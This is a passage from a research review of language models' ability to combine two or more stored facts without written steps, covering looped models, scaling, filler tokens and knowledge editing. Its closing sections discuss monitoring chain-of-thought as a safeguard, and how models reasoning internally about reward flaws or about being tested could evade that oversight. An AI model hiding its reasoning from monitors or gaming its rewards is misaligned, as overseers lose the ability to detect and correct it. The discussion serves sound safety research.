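| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | 5%, same graph | 7.2 | 137 | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues | 50%, separate graph | 2 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 50%, separate graph | 2 | 0 | At most 1.2% |
| Zhang and Chen, more examples | 50%, separate graph | 4 | 0 | At most 7.2% |

The choice of loss does not explain the difference, because Kohli et al. and Fu et al. both trained only on answers, and Zhang and Chen's plain loop failed with either loss. The sentence format doesn't explain it either, because on the symbolic task the same loop scored 78% on the first graph and 0% on the second, close to what Fu et al. found.

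A more likely reason is that the 5% tests let the model learn each bridge in a usable form. If Ben has been a bridge 137 times, training has repeatedly pushed the state for Ben towards a form the second pass can use. The layers can then apply an unexposed fact about Ben to that state. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the bridge's state after the first pass and its token embedding, about twice what Fu and colleagues measured. Fu and colleagues' training does not directly push the entities of the second graph towards such a form.

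The number of two-hop examples also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of longer training. When Zhang and Chen doubled the examples and trained only on answers, the plain loop's accuracy on new questions about the first graph rose from about 20% to 100%, but OOD accuracy hardly moved. In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, OOD accuracy improved last, and their two-pass model processed about 2.2 billion examples before it converged. Zhang and Chen stopped after 90 million, so their plain loop might have needed more training, more examples, or both. None of these studies tested a plain loop on a separate graph with as many examples per fact as Kohli and colleagues used.

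The harder test is closer to the case of Russ and Hay, where none of the bridges in the test had been used as a bridge before. The 5% test is more like learning a new fact about a famous person, who has probably been a bridge many times in the training text.

### Language models pretrained with loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the largest looped models discussed here in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and run their layers four times. On most benchmarks they match standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Looping saves parameters but not computation, since each additional pass takes as much computation as the first.

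Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, depend heavily on the number of passes:

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |

Ouro learned to spread its work over four passes, so its low scores after one pass do not show how well a standard model of the same size would do. The decline after the fourth pass resembles overthinking. The decline is much steeper in a version of the larger model that writes out its reasoning. That version's score on olympiad problems fell from 76% with four passes to 39% with eight.

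Zhu and colleagues also trained small models to find out where the advantage comes from. On invented biographies, looped and standard models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not help them store more facts, but it did help them use what they had stored. One test asked the models to work out long arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a standard 12-layer model scored 34.8%, while three layers run four times scored 92.2%. Six layers run twice did no better than the standard model, so the benefit depends on how the model divides its computation into passes.

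Zhu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the two-hop problem, using Yao and colleagues' three-hop task. A six-layer model learned the task from fewer examples when it looped through its layers more times, and it learned faster than the same model without loops. But the test held out questions, not facts, so the looped models may only be more efficient at learning to combine facts that already appeared in multi-hop questions during training.

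Fu and colleagues also pretrained DiscoLoop and two other looped models on ordinary text. Each model had 440 million parameters, made four passes through 24 layers, and trained on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain loop and 49.8 for PonderLM, which passes only embeddings from one pass to the next. The gain is small, and each model was trained only once. The benchmarks cover skills such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage, so a model could improve on them without getting better at two-hop questions.

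Studies of the internal states of pretrained looped models have not settled whether these models compose facts. Kohli and colleagues cite two studies of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. One found little evidence of latent reasoning in the model's intermediate states. The other found that the states leading to correct answers differed measurably from those leading to wrong ones, but this could be true whether or not the model was composing facts.

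None of the evaluations of Ouro or the pretrained DiscoLoop tests whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately. One could fine-tune Ouro on the documents about Russ and Hay, then ask it directly where Russ's spouse was born. If looping works in pretrained models as it does in Kohli and colleagues' small ones, Ouro should do better than chance. If the bridge also has to be supplied as an embedding, Ouro may still fail. In that case, a pretrained DiscoLoop would be the more informative model to test.

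## How the failure changes with model size and in newer models

The compositionality gap that Press and colleagues measured did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models, because accuracy on two-hop questions rose more slowly than accuracy on single facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues later found a possible reason when they tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first hop improved with size, but the second did not.

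### Measuring each hop separately

The researchers used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity and recorded how strongly layer $l$ pointed to Stevie Wonder:

$$R^{(l)}=\log p^{(l)}(\text{first token of }e_2).$$

They then changed the description so that it no longer fitted Wonder, either by naming a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out who sang "Superstition", $R$ should be higher for the original prompt than for the changed one. A model that ignored the description would pass this test about half the time.

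For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. Their consistency score is

$$C=-\tfrac12\big[H(p_1,p_2)+H(p_2,p_1)\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree. They nudged the hidden state $h$ in the direction that raises $R$ fastest and checked whether $C$ rose too:

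$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,C\big(h+\alpha\nabla_h R\big)\right|_{\alpha=0}>0.$$

If thinking more of Stevie Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him, it is presumably using what it knows about him. Chance is again 50%, and a model with random weights scored exactly that. These are the shares of prompts that passed, at the layer where the share was highest:

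| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, against a different song or other entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, against a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The trends for the two hops diverge more when the results are split by question type. The smallest model passed the first-hop test more than 80% of the time on 18 of the 52 types, and the largest did so on 34. For the second-hop test, the number of types above 80% fell from 10 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest.

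The second-hop test could miss an improvement in larger models. The nudge strengthens the bridge as an output by making "Stevie" more likely as the next word. If a larger model looks up Wonder's mother from a different representation of him, the nudge may not strengthen that representation. The test also records only whether the two answers move closer together, not by how much or whether either is right. A second hop that doesn't improve with model size is a plausible reason for the flat gap in GPT-3, but nobody ran this test on GPT-3.

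Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured how model size affected final answers, using their questions without known shortcuts. They counted only questions for which all the models being compared knew both facts. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Larger open models also did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps. GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the questions for which it knew both facts when it used a chain of thought, and 7.6% when it didn't.

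The 7.6% score mostly measures performance on questions whose bridge is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in the dataset. Only 166 have a country as the bridge. The small gain from size was therefore measured mostly on the hardest kind of question, and it could be larger for other kinds.

More training can help even if the model stays the same size. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 557 versions of OLMo 7B saved during pretraining. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the head and answer entities had never appeared together. Twelve is a small number, but memorised links between the two names can't explain those correct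 answers.

### When extra capacity goes into memorising

A larger model can also do worse. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on the links in a knowledge graph and asked them to fill in missing ones. If A is B's father and B is C's father, for example, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather. It never trains on that link, but it trains on other families with all three links. Each test question offered ten possible answers.

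One of the graphs came from Freebase, a public database, and had 14,505 entities and 310,116 links. As the models got larger, their loss on the training links fell steadily, but their loss on the missing links fell and then rose, at least when training was long. The larger models were learning the given links more exactly but the rules behind them less well, which is the usual sign of memorisation.

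Stopping training earlier avoids most of the damage. When Wang, Tan and colleagues compared the best version of each model from any point in training, the larger models could match the smaller ones but did no better. On a fixed graph, there seems to be a smallest model size that reaches the best possible score, and adding parameters beyond that doesn't improve it.

The researchers could predict this size from the graph. They defined a graph's search entropy as

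$$H(G)=N_e\,(\log\lambda+H^r),$$

where $N_e$ is the number of entities. The two terms in brackets measure how uncertain the next step of a random walk is: $\log\lambda$ covers which entity comes next ($\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of connections), and $H^r$ covers which relation leads there. The best size grew by about 124 parameters for each bit of this entropy. A graph with 10,000 entities and 10 bits of uncertainty at each would need about 12.4 million parameters.

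This works out to 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 bits for storing facts. The two figures measure different things, as the researchers point out, so they don't show that reasoning over a fact takes 250 times as much room as storing it.

The result seems to conflict with the random-world experiments in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, where training far past memorisation made composition work and larger models learned it sooner. One difference is that those questions named both relations, while in the graph experiments the model also has to discover which pairs of relations imply the missing one. The training data matters in both. Wang, Tan and colleagues found that including more links that followed from others improved accuracy, up to a point. These experiments don't predict that frontier models will get worse as they get larger, because those models also train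 on more text.

### Two, three and four hops in newer models

In January 2026, Greenblatt published results showing a much clearer improvement. The test used the unusual questions described earlier, such as the one about technetium and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which are hard to guess or memorise. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a number, often an atomic number or the age at which somebody died. The number then identifies an element, a US state or the winner of a prize, and longer chains add a question about that state or person.

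The model had to give the answer immediately, and a reply that began with any other words counted as wrong. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. The results for two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, depended on whether the prompt contained filler tokens, which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
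|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

Accuracy drops more steeply at four hops than one might expect. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 60% chance of making each connection between facts, it would answer 60% of two-hop questions, which need one connection, 36% of three-hop questions, which need two, and about 22% of four-hop questions, which need three. It actually answers 34% of the three-hop questions but does little better than guessing on the four-hop ones. The longer questions may contain harder facts, but the model seems to reach some limit between three hops and four.

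Missing knowledge explains few of the failures. When Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on the separate steps, it got 99.7% of them right. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

Familiarity of the facts seems to matter, at least for some models. When Greenblatt kept only questions about elements and the order in which states joined the union, which seemed likely to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling prizewinners, which the smaller set left out.

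#### Could Gemini have been reasoning in secret?

Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that it would continue straight to the answer, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to pass on the reasoning, some of Gemini's correct answers would have relied on that reasoning rather than latent composition.

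Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%. The model's reply was limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the scores. The model also did badly on tasks that are very hard without written steps, including the four-hop questions, which should have been easy if it were secretly reasoning in its reply. The Opus 4 results don't depend on this workaround and are also well above GPT-4's.

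### What filler tokens add

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions, even though the numbers contain no information relevant to the questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well, and accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler or more repeats.

Each filler token adds another position at which the model can compute. Through attention, that position can use information from the question, and later positions can use its results. But every position has the same number of layers, and information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel without giving it a longer sequence of layers. Writing "John Lennon" does give it a longer sequence, because the output of the last layer becomes input to the first.

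The gain is therefore evidence about where the model stores facts. If Gemini 3 Pro fails a question and then answers it correctly with filler, the second fact must already have been in a layer that the bridge could reach, because 300 extra positions would not have helped if the model had stored the fact only in lower layers. Back-patching repairs failures by running the lower layers again, but filler repairs some without doing so, so the order of the layers can't have been the whole problem for those questions.

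Nobody has established what the model does at the extra positions. It may look up several candidate bridges at once, or keep a partial result somewhere that doesn't also have to predict the next word. Repeating the question has the additional advantage that each word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In a single copy of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", "performer" can't attend to "Imagine" because "Imagine" comes later.

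### Gao's prediction

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about what models would be able to answer directly by 2026:

- What do you get if you add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death?
- Which element's atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube?

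Greenblatt asked several models both questions. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first correctly in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro answered the second correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern. When the models had to add two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. These are each model's results with repeated questions or filler, whichever worked better for that model.

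A model that adds two facts can recall both at the same time, as in the comparison tasks discussed earlier. To name the element, it must first finish the sum and then look up the element with that number. Opus 4.5 knows the elements by number, so the fall from 85.7% to 7.3% measures how hard that last dependent step is. Gemini 3 Pro could even add six recalled numbers and get within 10 of the right answer 75% of the time, although half of the answers were above about 288.

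Greenblatt concluded that Gao was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes". The evidence is strong for the first question, but for the second it depends on Gemini 3 Pro and therefore on the workaround for its reasoning. The successful prompts also included 20 worked examples, which the market's rules were probably not meant to allow, although Greenblatt found a longer prompt that worked without them.

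### Following a chain in the prompt

When the prompt contains all the facts, the model only has to follow the chain from one to the next. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested how this ability develops across 64 pretraining runs of models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The two-hop question about birth years is seven short sentences long, or about 100 tokens, and has three possible answers.

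Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%. A model could get this score by following the chain in a quarter of the cases and guessing in the rest, or by ruling out one of the three years. All the other models scored within five percentage points of guessing, including 8-billion-parameter models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Models that combine attention with a fixed-size memory did not answer two-hop questions reliably either.

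The models could read the facts, since they all scored at least 99.1% when a similar prompt stated the person's birth year directly. Allen-Zhu, who wrote the paper, expects larger models to learn the two-hop version and recommends adding simple examples of this kind early in pretraining. The paper doesn't test that remedy in its large runs, which cost about $100,000 each at 8 billion parameters.

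Greenblatt got very different results from Opus 4.5 on a comparable task. The prompt included a table for every hop, such as one listing the winner of the physics prize in each year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of the four-hop ones.

The two tests differ in many ways besides model size. Opus 4.5 had extensive training after pretraining, and it could match strings in a table instead of interpreting sentences about people born in the same year. It is more useful to compare Opus 4.5's own results from memory and with tables. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, answering fewer than 31% of two-hop questions. With tables, it could follow chains twice as long. It evidently has enough layers for three or four lookups in a row, so its difficulty with two-hop questions from memory must have to do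 with retrieving the facts from its weights.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, gives no results for two-hop questions. The available figures come from outside researchers. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Rohan Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for either model.

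Four of the prompts form a ladder. All of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to a particular city's airport. The city is always Belgrade, but the description of it gets longer:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
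| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Sol's 30% may include some lucky guesses, because most surnames have between four and ten letters. Guessing doesn't explain Astra's scores on the longer versions, since Sol could have guessed there too and almost never got them right. The last step added Einstein's birthplace, which is well known, yet Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20%. The length of the chain seems to matter more here than the difficulty of the facts, though the 20% comes from only 20 attempts.

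Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The estimates are informal and come from hand-picked prompts, and Subramani warns that the hop counts may be off by one in places. The questions were new, so Astra cannot have memorised them.

The improvement might come from looping. The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth (Fortune, 2026, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts*), which would make it a looped transformer (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, 2026). OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited how far the model uses recurrent depth.

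Subramani says the longest sequence of steps Astra can perform between tokens is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone probably doesn't explain such a large improvement. Subramani suggests that looping helps because each pass lets the model retrieve facts from its early layers again, using far more information about the bridge than a single written word could carry. This matches what looping does in small models. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, but Subramani doesn't consider that an explanation, because something must allow the extra retrievals.

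Comparing Astra with Sol cannot settle this, because the two models differ in much more than looping. A better test would be to run Astra with fewer passes, as researchers have done with the open Ouro models. Even then, a model trained for several passes might do badly with only one for unrelated reasons.

#### The trend across many tasks

Improvement on two-hop questions is part of a broader improvement in what models can do without written steps. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that each model completes half the time without a chain of thought. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). An earlier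 study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days with a chain of thought. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most progress began to come from written reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) applies the same method to Astra and estimates a time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to fit a curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. One reader objected that nothing in the data supports this assumption, and that Astra might well succeed on some tasks that take two to four hours.

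Astra scored 100% on N-hop Lookup, a benchmark with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The benchmark's name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If it does, Astra, like Opus 4.5, can follow a much longer chain when it doesn't have to recall the facts.

Filler tokens also helped Astra on some tasks. With 500 of them, its score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. But ten filler tokens lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

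### What improves with scale?

Newer models tend to have more parameters and layers, to be trained on more text, and to have learned more facts. Most developers don't publish the details. A rising score alone can't show which of these changes caused the improvement. Some of the experiments change only one of them, or at least hold one fixed.

Poor recall of single facts explains little of the remaining failure. Opus 4.5 could recall almost every fact it needed but still failed most two-hop questions. Recalling a bridge entity from a description is a separate skill, which did improve with model size in Llama 2.

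More layers help in small models. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that on logic problems, models needed more layers for their direct answers to match written reasoning, and that adding attention heads was not enough. But Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers, was no better at the second hop than the 7B model, with 32. Opus 4.5 has enough layers to follow three links in a table, so a shortage of layers more likely explains the collapse at four hops than the failures at two.

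Filler tokens provide the cleanest evidence that more computation per answer helps, because they add computation without changing the model's weights. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60%, but they don't account for the gap between its 46% without filler and GPT-4's score of under 10%. The most capable models gained the most from filler, so using the extra token positions is partly a learned skill.

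Duplicated facts and more compositional exposure are much harder to tell apart. A larger model has room to store more facts a second time in its upper layers, and a model trained on more text has seen more facts used as second hops. Either could explain why Opus 4 did better on familiar facts. If exposure causes the duplication, the two are stages of one process. OLMo's progress during pretraining shows that a model can gain some ability without getting larger. The larger models that Karmim and colleagues trained only on biographies still scored 1%, which suggests that increasing size without exposure helps little.

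Researchers could separate these explanations by training models of several sizes on the same text and recording how often each fact appears as a second hop. If larger models still do better when exposure is equal, room for duplicate facts probably matters. Restoring some layers to their original state after fine-tuning, as Feng and colleagues did with OLMo, would show whether larger models place more new facts in their upper layers. Neither experiment requires a frontier model, but both would need a wider range of model sizes than researchers have used so far.

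The results for Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4 and Astra all come from questions about real facts rather than synthetic ones. Pretraining text covers the subjects of these questions, such as elements, states and prizes, from many angles, often with one fact leading to another. The largest model that Balesni and colleagues tested on Russ and Hay was GPT-4o, and it answered at chance. Astra can get from Einstein's birthplace to an element in one attempt out of five, but it might still fail to say where Russ's spouse was born after learning the two facts in separate documents.

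## Consequences for knowledge editing and for monitoring written reasoning

A model that learned in 2021 that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister will go on naming him after he leaves office. Training a new model is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model's weights. An edit keeps the subject and relation of a stored fact and replaces its object:

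$$(s,r,o)\rightarrow(s,r,o^*).$$

For example, an edit might replace (United Kingdom, prime minister, Boris Johnson) with (United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak). The answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should then change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. The edit doesn't mention Murty, so the model has to combine the new fact with what it learned about Sunak in training.

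### Two tests of edited models

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether answers change in this way. Their questions chain two to four facts from Wikidata, and most of the edits are fictional. In one case, James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, becomes the creator of WALL-E, and the university moves its headquarters to Beijing, so the employer of WALL-E's creator is now based in Beijing.

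The researchers edited GPT-J in four ways. Fine-tuning trained a single layer on the new fact. MEND uses a second network to turn the training signal into a small weight change. ROME rewrites an association in one MLP layer, and MEMIT does so across several layers. In the table, the unedited model had to give the original answers and the edited models the new ones:

| Method | Edits recalled | Multi-hop, answered directly | Multi-hop, with written steps |
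|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every original fact in these chains but still failed about 60% of the questions. Editing made its performance much worse. On a second set of questions, about real changes between 2021 and 2023, GPT-J recalled every edit that ROME made, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

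Writing out the steps recovered only part of the loss, so poor latent composition can't fully explain it. Zhong and colleagues think the editing methods hard-code a new answer without integrating the fact into the rest of the model's knowledge.

Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate memory. The model splits a question into parts, answers each part, and checks each answer against the most relevant edit. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on the real changes was 91.1%, and 85.5% when the memory held all 1,868 of them. The model writes out the bridge, so it doesn't need to combine the facts latently.

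*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called RippleEdits. It checks six things, including whether an edit carries over to other names for the same person and whether unrelated facts stay unchanged. Two of the six are two-hop tests. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model has to name the profession of Prince's sibling in one test, which uses the new fact as the first hop. In the other, it has to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, so the new fact is the second hop.

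The scores cover only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model knew. In GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both two-hop tests, MEMIT 35% and 39%, and MEND 17% and 14%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave the best overall results.

In a sample of 200 failures across the six tests, a Llama model edited with ROME gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It declined to answer in 45%, for instance by calling the answer unknown, and produced something wrong or unrelated in the rest.

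### Where to put the new prime minister

GPT-J has 28 layers. Suppose we write the fact about Sunak into just one of them, and the model needs until layer 8 to work out that Stonehenge is in the United Kingdom:

| Prompt | Edit in layer 5 | Edit in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister of the United Kingdom is | Sunak | Sunak |
| The spouse of the prime minister of the United Kingdom is | Sunak appears early, so later layers can look up his wife | Sunak appears late, with few layers left to look up his wife |
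| The prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands is | The United Kingdom appears after layer 5 has run, so the model misses the edit | The edit is still ahead, so the model can use it |

With either edit, the model can answer the one-hop question, but neither edit works for both two-hop questions. An editor usually can't know in advance whether a future question will need the fact for its first or second hop.

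He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by using ROME at different depths in GPT-J. They had 240 questions with an edited first hop and 359 with an edited second hop. "Recall" here means answering a reworded one-hop question about the edited fact:

| Edited layer | First hop edited: recall | First hop edited: two-hop | Second hop edited: recall | Second hop edited: two-hop |
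|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers, 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Late edits are also harder to recall when the wording changes, which exaggerates the fall in two-hop scores for first-hop edits and hides part of the rise for second-hop edits. Dividing each two-hop score by the matching recall score roughly corrects for this. Between layers 5 and 20, the corrected score falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits and rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits, as the Stonehenge example predicts.

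Writing the same fact into six layers helped a great deal with second hops but damaged the model. On a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that survived an edit fell from 76% to 17%, and the model's text became very repetitive. The edited model was also more likely to stop at the bridge and answer "Sunak" when asked for his wife.

Edits may also fail for a reason besides depth, because ROME ties the new fact to the internal pattern that the subject's name produces. When the model works out the United Kingdom from "Stonehenge", the pattern may be too different to trigger the edit, even if the edited layer has yet to run. The same mismatch between a bridge as an output and as an input may affect Russ and Hay.

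The performance of other editing methods also depends on the position of the edited fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that PMET, another method that edits MLP layers, does much better when the edited fact comes first. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse for WISE, which edits late layers.

### Better edits in 2025 and 2026

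Yao, Fang and colleagues' method, CaKE, fine-tunes all the layers on small exercises that require the new fact. If an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, one exercise says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks which page mentions that person's country. On a revised version of MQuAKE, CaKE raised the multi-hop accuracy of Llama 3 8B to 57.1%, compared with 15.5% for ROME and 10.0% for MEMIT.

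Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, edit selected neurons in the layers that a multi-hop question uses. They report that this improves on PMET by 9% on GPT-J and 37% on Qwen3-8B.

Average scores like these can hide a large weakness. When an edit changes the last fact in a chain, the right answer is the very word that the edit trained the model to produce. Shi found that such questions made up 241 of 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and that plain fine-tuning already did well on them. The question about the prime minister's wife is of the other kind, where the new fact comes first and the answer appears nowhere in the edit. Shi scored 213 of these separately:

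| Method, on Qwen2.5-7B | All two-hop questions | Only the first fact edited | Similar facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 30% | 42% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 19% | 53% | 98% |
| LEGIBLE | 83% | 71% | 66% |

AlphaEdit, which edits early MLP layers as ROME does, has the opposite weakness to fine-tuning. It works fairly well when the edited fact comes first, but accuracy was only 9% on questions in which just the second fact had changed.

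LEGIBLE is Shi's method, and the source of the improved scores on questions like the one about Nadia. It adds a loss term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o^*)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o^*)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the state in layer $t$ after a description such as "the country of origin of gelato", and $e_t(o^*)$ is the state the original model forms when it reads the new answer, say "Portugal", in a neutral sentence. Training moves the two states closer together, so the model comes to treat the description like the name. A further term keeps the states for other subjects of the same relation close to their original values. After an edit that changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, models edited with fine-tuning and CaKE gave the capital of that country as Rome, while the model edited with LEGIBLE gave Lisbon.

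The model answered only 54% of the same 213 questions correctly with its original facts, so it combined edited facts better than facts from pretraining. Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts the model already knew, which added no information. Accuracy on new two-hop questions that used those facts rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. This is good evidence that some failures come from how a model stores a fact, not from an inability to combine facts.

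LEGIBLE still loses about a third of the similar facts that the model knew before. Its score falls from 71% to 50% under stricter scoring, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer. These MQuAKE tests also edit one case at a time, but anyone maintaining a deployed model would need to make many changes at once.

### The case for reading a model's steps

Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions because of a different practical problem, which is that people can't see how models reach their decisions. They argue that this causes many of the risks from AI agents, such as an attacker hijacking an agent or a model exploiting flaws in its training rewards. A chain of thought makes some of the process readable, but it can reveal less when the model is able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

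If a model can't get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono without writing "John Lennon", a reader will see the intermediate step. Causing serious harm would take much more complicated reasoning, so a model that can't combine even two facts internally would presumably have to write out much of a harmful plan, and a person or a second model could then notice it.

It would also ease the concern, noted by Balesni and colleagues, that a chain of thought does not always reflect the process that led to an answer. If the model needs a written step to reach the answer, that step must be part of the process.

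#### Why the failure is a poor basis for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni and colleagues advise against basing one on two-hop failures, partly because recalling trivia differs from the reasoning that matters most for safety. To name the wife of the singer who recorded "Imagine", a model has to retrieve two facts from its weights. A model reasoning about a flaw in its reward, or about how its developers are testing it, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt or know them unusually well. Models can often combine facts in a prompt that they could not combine from memory, so a trivia test may underestimate what they can do there.

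The results also depend heavily on the setup. Llama 3 8B scored zero on Russ and Hay but had some success with Nadia's favourite programming language, and LEGIBLE made it succeed much more often on such questions without any two-hop training examples. Balesni and colleagues note that they tested simple questions on models behind the frontier and cannot clearly explain the pattern they found. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict which other tasks a model would fail. They therefore recommend testing oversight directly, on agents doing realistic tasks.

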